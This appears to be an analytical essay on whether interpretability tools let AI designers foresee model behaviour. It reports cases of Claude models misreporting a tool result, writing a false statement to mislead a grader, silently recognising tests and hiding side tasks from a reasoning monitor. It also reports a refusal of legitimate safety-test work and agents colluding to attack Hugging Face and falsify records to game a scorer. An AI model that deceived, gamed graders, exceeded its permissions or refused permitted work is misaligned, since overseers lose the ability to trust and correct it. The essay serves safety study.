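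That inference is a better example of foresight than most because it concerns models that did not exist yet. The system card for the later Claude Sonnet 5 offers a hint that it was right. Anthropic reports there that sycophancy had fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6, while excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising replies had become slightly more common. But the two cards describe somewhat different faults, and an experienced designer might have expected the same side effect without amplifying anything.

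The Sonnet 4.5 findings influenced Anthropic's testing more clearly than they influenced the model's release. The company released the model, judged it very likely to be among the most trustworthy available, and said the results pointed strongly to a need for more realistic tests. It also recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. The system card for its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, again included an experiment on suppressing evaluation awareness. Anthropic also used features to follow up isolated cases in which that model had deceived by omission, again after the behaviour had been noticed.

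### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian, Arabic or another language. Researchers investigated this in the pre-release audit using natural language autoencoders, which describe a model's activations in words.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language well before the model wrote any of it, and hardly mentioned any other foreign language. In one transcript, the model answered an English request in Russian. The request contained the word "vodka", but this does not seem to have caused the switch, since "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the model had reached that word, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The descriptions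 suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian.

The researchers guessed that some training examples were malformed. If someone had translated a Russian request into English but left the answer in Russian, a model could learn to look for signs of a foreign speaker behind ordinary English. The researchers later found training data that matched this description, which is good confirmation because the faulty examples exist whether or not the autoencoder's descriptions are true. Retraining the model without those examples would better test whether they caused the switching.

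People had already seen the switching, so the tool gave no advance warning of it. The tool did narrow the search through an enormous amount of training data, and a company that knows how the mistake arose can check for it before training its next model.

### A wrong answer and a strange excuse

An automated audit revealed another fault in Opus 4.6, which sometimes ignored surprising results from tools. In one test, a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though it had been instructed to report results accurately.

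A correct answer would not excuse misreporting a tool's result, so the auditors wanted to know whether the model had meant to deceive. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and then relied on that answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to mislead anyone.

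To check this, they used an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much different features contributed to a particular output. In the graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were active as the model processed the question, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. This confirms where the number came from, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had no plan to deceive, because a model could work out the answer early and also plan to hide the conflict.

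In the third case, someone asked Opus 4.6 to help make safety tests more realistic, so that models would find them harder to recognise. The model refused, partly on the grounds that this would undermine safety tests, which is nearly the opposite of the truth. Anthropic's researchers worried that this reason was a cover story, according to the model's system card.

Features related to harmful and deceptive requests were active while the model was still reading the request. An activation oracle, which answers questions about activations, also described a harmful request that called for a refusal. The researchers then checked where the model gave its odd excuse and found no new activity in features for concealment or false excuses. They concluded that the model had probably mistaken a harmless request for a harmful one.

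That seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence is better for one half of it than for the other. Activity on the request itself suggests that the model detected something harmful there. An inactive feature is evidence against concealment only if that feature is normally active when a model conceals something, and the researchers would need known cases of concealment to measure how often that happens. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability.

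### Claude Mythos Preview and the imagined grader

In a transcript from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model was told not to use macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had used none.

Anyone could read both the macro and the false statement, but the model's written output included no reason for either. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions contained explicit reasoning about a grader and presented the false statement as a way to mislead it.

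If true, this explanation would be more useful than the fact alone, because a model that writes for an imagined grader may also do so in tasks unrelated to macros. The researchers supported it with their odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6, which suggests that unspoken reasoning about rewards can influence a model's behaviour. But that experiment used a different model and a different task, so the motive in the original transcript remains a hypothesis.

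### Awareness that a model does not mention

Designers can't measure evaluation awareness just by counting how often a model remarks on a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a striking comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
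| Mentioned being tested without prompting | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |

The newer model made about four-fifths fewer unprompted remarks about being tested, but it was more than three times as likely to identify a test when asked. Counting only the unprompted remarks would therefore have suggested that awareness had fallen. Asking is also an imperfect measure, because the question can make a model consider a possibility that had not occurred to it.

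Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They chose 50 random tokens from Opus's replies in each transcript and had a language model judge the autoencoder's description of each one. If any description indicated that Opus recognised a test, they counted the whole transcript as showing awareness.

One test gives a model the chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down. Opus 4.6 declined and never wrote that it suspected a test, but one of the method's descriptions included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across many tests, the method found awareness of being tested even where the model almost never mentioned it. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

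A transcript counts as aware if the judge flags even one of its 50 descriptions, so small error rates matter. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary descriptions, it would flag about 5% of ordinary transcripts. The low rate on real programming work suggests that such mistakes were rare, although 50 transcripts is a small sample. Those two false alarms also show that the method can mistake discussion of tests for a belief that the conversation is itself a test.

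Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case in which they would know when a model recognised a test. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the sign § in its answer whenever it did, and to leave all mention of tests out of its reasoning. They then checked whether other tools could predict the sign from the activations before it appeared. Ten probes, 22 ways of using the Jacobian lens (which turns activations into lists of words) and several versions of an activation oracle all failed to do so reliably.

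The result is discouraging, but it applies to a narrow kind of awareness. In the main version of the experiment, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, but in only 0.2% of a set of honeypots, which are situations that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. The model had mostly learned to mark exam questions, whereas designers care most about suspicion in honeypots. The researchers also built every tool on the original model and did not include natural language autoencoders in the comparison.

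In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that references to being tested appear significantly more often in the model's output than in that of earlier models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. The company has found only modest effects on behaviour so far.

Models' reasoning has become less revealing about some other things. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers tell a model to complete a harmful side task in secret while a weaker model reads its reasoning. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Opus 4.6 completed the task unnoticed in 18% of attempts, significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also said that the model's reasoning had come to reveal much less about misbehaviour. Both developers learned how much a reader of the reasoning might miss, which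 is useful to know in advance even though it doesn't identify the misbehaviour.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

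The agents were taking a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each had to obtain a secret piece of data by using one specified weakness in a program. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the permitted way, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

METR's reconstruction of events contains no warning from an explanation tool. OpenAI began a security investigation on July 5 because the agents' activity had caused an outage the day before. Its staff paused some tests, worked on the security weakness they had found, and replaced the affected system with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' earlier messages. They approved a restart on July 7. Agents were communicating again by July 8, and the main attack began on July 11.

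The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't establish whether a monitor raised an alarm that staff overlooked, or whether one was reading these agents' reasoning. But on June 26, two weeks before the attack, an agent noted in plain language in its chain of thought that others doing different tasks had made a bulletin board and were trying to help one another. A language model checking for unauthorised cooperation could have flagged that passage without access to activations. This would have shown that the agents were communicating, but predicting that they would go on to attack another company would have required a further inference.

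### How METR worked out the motive

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens, so the researchers gave most of the reading to other agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched for patterns and picked out passages for people to inspect. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

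METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many of them already had a way to produce the secret data without solving the task, but they believed the scorer would check their transcripts and reject anything obtained by a forbidden route. OpenAI had not included such a check, so as far as METR could tell, these agents could have earned full marks by submitting data produced this way.

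That accounts for the plan, but many agents joined after others had started it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and found that over 90% soon took part. In their reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training to cooperate with other agents might explain some of this. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a version of the report posted on the forum LessWrong, pointed to one agent that called the activity malicious and refused to join.

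The explanation fits the reasoning, the messages and the course of events, since the agents' interest in Hugging Face declined partly because they found little there about the scorer. But METR could not test the explanation on the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model after the incident. The investigators could not give it solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat, or compare its stated reasons with its activations.

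Their own explainer was also unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of whoever they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious change an innocent description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have exaggerated the problem because other agents had approved the change.

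GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie. Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of bias in its own models by having them grade transcripts and changing only the name of the supposed author. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were measurably more lenient when a transcript was attributed to Claude. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

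The agents' attempts to cheat also affected the evidence. METR found falsified records of actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small and obvious tests, but better falsification would have been harder to detect. The agents showed little interest in disguising their *reasoning*, because they apparently assumed the scorer would not read it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests one possible reason is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought. If so, that policy may have preserved the evidence of the agents' motive.

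One of the investigators wrote about the incident in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. METR's account should make a repeat less surprising, at least when agents have impossible tasks and a way to communicate. The account doesn't explain how training produced agents that would behave like this, a question OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave out. METR thinks a full investigation should trace such behaviour to particular training runs where possible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Designers would need that information to judge whether their next model is likely to do the same.

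### The cases side by side

| Behaviour | Explainer | When the explanation came | Check by another method | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in tests it recognises | Features and other directions, suppressed one at a time | After the model had mentioned tests, but before release | Random features and comparison with older models | A call for more realistic tests |
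| Opus 4.6 switches language | Natural language autoencoder | After the behaviour | Matching faults in the training data | None described, though the researchers found a likely source |
| Opus 4.6 ignores a tool's result | Natural language autoencoder | After an automated audit found it | Attribution graph, for the source of the number only | None described |
| Opus 4.6 refuses safety work | Features and an activation oracle | After the refusal | The two tools agreed | None described |
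| Opus 4.6 recognises tests silently | Natural language autoencoder | Before the model said anything about it | Comparison with real use, and changes to prompts and activations | None described |
| Mythos Preview makes a false statement in its code | Natural language autoencoder | After the statement | A related experiment on another model | None described |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | Language models reading messages and reasoning | After the attack | Partial checks by people | Outside METR's investigation |

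The silent awareness in Opus 4.6 is the best candidate for a finding that a tool revealed before anyone could have read it in a transcript. But the researchers already knew what to look for, because Sonnet 4.5 had openly shown the same awareness months earlier.

### Successes and failures that nobody publishes

Most of these examples come from Anthropic, which trained the models, built some of the tools and chose which results to publish. If a team tried a tool on 100 strange behaviours, got a useful explanation for ten and published the best five, readers would see five successes and none of the 90 failures.

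This problem remains when outsiders investigate. OpenAI agreed the questions and dates with METR in advance and could remove any non-public information. METR took no payment and says that its report notes any omission that matters to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its editing choices were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on LessWrong argued that companies should instead give a neutral body the kind of access that investigators of American transport accidents have.

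A surprise that a tool prevents may leave no public trace either. If engineers use an explanation to remove a fault during training, users never encounter it, and outsiders learn of it only if the company writes it up. The public record may therefore leave out many of the tools' successes. It also leaves out failures, because a fault that every tool missed is unknown until somebody finds it another way, and nobody can say whether more successes or more failures are missing.

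There is no comparison group, because a company does not release the same model twice, once with the help of explanations and once without. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's tests, but the two also had different training, so the difference does not show whether looking inside the model helped. The language-switching case also does not show that the autoencoder was necessary. A program that searched for training examples with the request in one language and the answer in another might have found the faulty data sooner, though it would also have flagged every legitimate request for a translation.

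None of these accounts includes probability estimates that the designers recorded before or after reading an explanation. If OpenAI's staff had recorded in June how likely they thought their agents were to attack another company, researchers could calculate how surprising the attack was and whether reading the June 26 transcript would have changed their estimate.

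## Which surprises could no explanation prevent?

Better tools might have made the attack on Hugging Face less surprising, but several researchers argue that some behaviour will be impossible to predict however good the tools become. A few of their arguments are mathematical proofs, but these rule out less than people often think.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given *non-trivial* property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program does with each input, not on how its code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One example is printing the word *danger* at some point.

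No checker can read any program and always answer correctly whether it will ever print "danger". If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers yes, the program stops without printing anything, and if the checker answers no, the program prints "danger". The checker is wrong about this program in both cases.

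*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theorem to recurrent networks, which feed earlier results back into later steps, so using a neural network does not by itself avoid the limit. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned.

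The theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but designers have one particular model. The theorem doesn't rule out a checker that is right about some programs and answers "don't know" about the rest, or proofs about a single network. For example, a tiny network might output 3a − 2b + 1, where *a* and *b* lie between 0 and 1. The output is highest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which gives 4. This proves, without any testing, that the output never exceeds 5 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs.

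A language model also accepts inputs of limited length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, and the model processes each in a fixed number of steps, so a computer could in principle check them all. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) accepts that exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but objects that the search may be hopelessly long and notes that even chess, with about 10⁴⁴ positions, is too large to exhaust. A proof like the one for the tiny network avoids the search, but proving that a large model never deceives anyone would be vastly harder, partly because someone would first have to define deception as exactly as "exceeds 5".

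Melo and colleagues recommend designing AI systems so that they always halt. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a guarantee for such a system may no longer hold once the system modifies itself. He proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no procedure can decide for every system whether the change will preserve its safety. Designers could still check an individual system, but they would have to do so again after each update. Fox (2024) also disputes the general conclusion in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, arguing that Rice's theorem doesn't always apply to traits such as being moral or contained.

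None of these results limits how well designers can estimate the probability that their own model will do a particular thing. Even if designers cannot prove that the model will never do it, they may know enough to put the chance at 1% instead of 30%.

### Processes with no shortcut

Stephen Wolfram calls a program *computationally irreducible* if nobody can predict its complex behaviour without running it. Certain cellular automata are like this. If an AI agent is too, an explanation good enough to predict its ten-thousandth action would take about as much work as letting it act ten thousand times.

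If an agent's behaviour were irreducible, an explanation would have no advantage over testing, but designers could still foresee the behaviour by running the agent before release. In practice, this is difficult because the test has to reproduce the conditions of real use, and capable models sometimes recognise tests.

Designers may also not need to predict every action. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable at a coarser level. They built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals but ignored the small details. Similarly, it may be impossible to predict which pages a shopping agent will visit, but if its bank card has a £100 limit, designers can predict that it won't spend more than £100 on the card. Coarse predictions are less useful when the harm comes from a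 small detail, such as one wrong digit in an account number.

### Predicting something smarter than oneself

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, offers a proof that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than any of them, even if they know its final goals. He argues that a person who could do so could make the same decisions as the system, and so would be as smart as it is. This contradicts the premise that the system is smarter than any person.

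The proof applies at most to someone who predicts every decision unaided. An ordinary player can predict some of a chess champion's moves, such as retaking a queen, without being a champion. A person who can read a system's activations might predict decisions they could never have reached alone, much as Anthropic's researchers saw "rabbit" in a description before Claude wrote the rhyme. Similarly, a pupil can give the same answers as a classmate by copying them, without being as clever. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can beat chance.

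His own examples point to another reply. The developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which move it would make each turn, but they could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Suppose a spectator gives each move the computer makes a 20% chance beforehand and its victory a 99% chance. Over 40 moves, the spectator's surprise at the moves totals 93 bits, while the surprise at the win is about 0.01 bits.

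That is reassuring for chess, where every legal move is harmless and the program can do nothing else. A commenter on Nanda's *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) observed that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, can't edit the board in a text file, but a much more general system told to win might cheat in a similar way. Yampolskiy warns that most routes to a desirable result are unsafe. It was easy to predict that the agents in OpenAI's hacking test would try to score well, but it was a surprise that they attacked another company to do it.

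Designers therefore need to know the system's goal and which kinds of action it will treat as acceptable, but they don't need to know its every move. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, who think people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, even if they can't predict its exact actions.

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. This may well be true, but a partial explanation can be enough to foresee what will happen. A patient who can't follow the chemistry of an anaesthetic can still understand that it is dangerous on a full stomach.

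### A terabyte in a paragraph

A system can be too large for people to understand even if it isn't smarter than they are. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is a billionfold reduction. If so short a text captured the model's behaviour, they argue, engineers could probably have built a much smaller model. A summary can preserve the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

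They also cite past attempts to explain models. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months analysing Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly, so the researchers could explain only part of what the model was doing. Another team found a clear pattern in the sentences that activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of text.

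The argument from size shows that no paragraph can describe everything a large model does. But designers can ask one question at a time, and the answer may be short however large the model is. Whether a model flatters its maker's employees is a yes-or-no question, and a thousand such answers would fit in 125 bytes. Showing that an answer is right is much harder, because an exception could be hidden anywhere in the network.

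No one person has to understand the whole explanation. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, yet a team can usually predict how it will fly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because engineers design an airliner's parts to affect one another in limited ways, while ordinary training puts no such limit on a neural network's parts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking each air molecule. They note that models often keep most of their behaviour after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that individual parts matter less than their organisation. This approach may well predict ordinary behaviour better, but a coarse description also leaves out unusual cases, so their objection to short explanations applies to this approach too.

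### Showing that deception is absent

If an explainer finds deception, researchers can check the finding, but Nanda is more worried about what they should conclude when it finds nothing. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed a deceptive part. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, the company had found at most about 3%, far below any of Nanda's thresholds.

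A clean report still lowers the chance that a model is deceptive, but it can't rule deception out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are deceptive, and that ten of them hide it in a form that none of the designers' tools can detect. Even if the tools catch the other 90 and never raise a false alarm, 10 of the 910 models with clean reports are deceptive. The chance of deception falls from 10% to 1.1%. More clean reports from the same tools can't lower it further, and the designers have no way of counting the ten deceptive models that remain.

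One commenter on Nanda's post suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the remaining 0.1%, along with any deception it contained. In reply, another commenter estimated that no existing explanation accounts for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny part of a model it tries to explain. A third doubted that understanding each piece would be enough, since something unwanted might emerge from how the pieces combine. The understood part would also have to work well enough for people to want to use it in place of the full model.

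Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that developers need a portfolio of different methods, and he doesn't conclude that they should abandon interpretability. He called himself a convert to probes, which are simple and dull but work. Even an unreliable tool can be useful in such a portfolio if it catches faults that the other methods miss. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he described how his team at Google DeepMind moved from trying to reverse-engineer models in full to work it could test on measurable safety tasks. One of his reasons was Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, where pushing a model's activations in one direction worked better than more complex methods.

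### The case for aiming at complete understanding

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks it is too early to give up on the larger goal. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares testing a model from outside to looking for a software bug by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state as it runs, may discover several false assumptions at once. He also argues that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters for foresight because future systems may differ greatly from today's.

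Gao points to progress since 2022, when a well-known explanation of one simple behaviour used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it does this by training new models to have simple internal connections, not by explaining existing models.

He also writes that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, and that complete understanding may turn out to be impossible. One demanding test would replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations, and check that the model still performed as well. A commenter on his post thought complete understanding was probably impossible, because an AI system absorbs much of the world's detail and no person can hold it all. Answering even one question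 perfectly would mean showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. The commenter added that if researchers settle for answers that are only more robust, their goal is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

Amodei hopes for something slightly different, a kind of brain scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults. In 2025 he bet that it would arrive within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to detect "most model problems" reliably by 2027. Neither goal requires proof that deception is absent, so both could be met even if Nanda is right. Amodei and Nanda disagree about how reliable the tools can become, and how soon. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, which is a danger if designers assume that a tool that detects most problems detects all of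 them.

### Surprises from outside the model

Even a complete understanding of a model would not cover the environment it acts in. Yampolskiy quotes Rahwan and Cebrian's observation that complex AI agents show some behaviours only when they interact with their surroundings and other agents.

Imagine two hotels on the same street, each with an AI agent that sets the price of a room. Hotel A's agent charges 2% less than Hotel B, to attract bargain hunters. Hotel B's agent charges 5% more than Hotel A, because its rooms are nicer. Each hotel has an explainer, and both explanations are complete and correct. The agents update their prices in turn once a day, so each day Hotel B's price is multiplied by

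0.98 × 1.05 = 1.029

A price that starts at £100 reaches about £1,744 after 100 days. Neither agent has a rule to keep raising prices, and neither explanation mentions a rise. If Hotel B's agent instead charged only 1% more than Hotel A, the daily multiplier would be 0.98 × 1.01, or 0.9898, and the price would fall to £36 after 100 days. Hotel A's agent is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from its explanation alone whether prices would rise or fall.

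Someone with both explanations could do the multiplication and foresee the result, but the hotels are competitors and have no reason to share their explanations. The calculation would also be much harder if the agents conversed freely instead of each following one rule. The roughly 1,200 agents on the message board in July could have formed about 720,000 pairs.

A mistake in the surroundings can matter just as much. Suppose an agent can break into other companies' computers only if someone has left a network open by accident. The designers think there is a 0.1% chance of that, and a 60% chance that the agent would take advantage of it. Their forecast is

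0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006

If the break-in happens, the designers' surprise is 10.7 bits. They might have learned from a perfect explanation that the agent was certain to exploit an open network, but that would have raised their forecast to 0.1% and reduced their surprise only to 10.0 bits. If they had inspected the network and found it open, their forecast would have been 60% and their surprise 0.7 bits. An explainer improves their estimate of what the agent will do in a given situation, but it can't show them which situations the agent will meet.

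Users and tools can also cause surprises. A tendency to delete files without asking is harmless in a chatbot with no access to files, but serious in an agent that manages a company's records. A user may also make a request that no designer imagined.

Some of the remaining surprise comes from chance, because a program usually picks each of a language model's words at random according to the model's probabilities. If a model complies with a certain dangerous request once in 100 attempts on average, its designers will still get 6.6 bits of surprise when it complies, even if they know the exact rate. They could make the program always pick the most likely word, but that would be a different system with different behaviour to predict.

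### Sorting the surprises

| Surprise | Could explaining the model prevent it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A consistent bias, such as favouring one country's interests | Yes, in principle | It affects many answers, and an experiment can confirm it |
| A crude shortcut, such as confusing shadows with potholes | Yes, in principle | Designers can work out where the shortcut will fail |
| Deception that begins only after a secret trigger | It could only become less likely | The cause may lie in a part of the network that nobody has explained |
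| An unexpected route to a known goal | It could only become less likely | Designers may learn which kinds of action the system accepts, but not every step |
| A runaway exchange between two agents | It could only become less likely | Designers need to understand both agents and know that they will meet |
| A network that someone left open | No | The mistake isn't in the model |
| An unlucky random choice of words | No | Perfect knowledge of the model gives only the odds |

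Where the table has a "no," designers can still inspect the network, limit what an agent can spend or delete, and watch what it does.

The right row also depends on how precisely the behaviour is described. No explanation of OpenAI's research model could have shown that its agents would attack Hugging Face on July 11, because that depended on security weaknesses, impossible tasks and what hundreds of other agents wrote. But an explanation, or a well-designed test, might have shown in June that agents like these would break rules together if they had an impossible task and a way to communicate. That forecast would not have included a target or date, but it would have given OpenAI a good reason to keep the agents from communicating.
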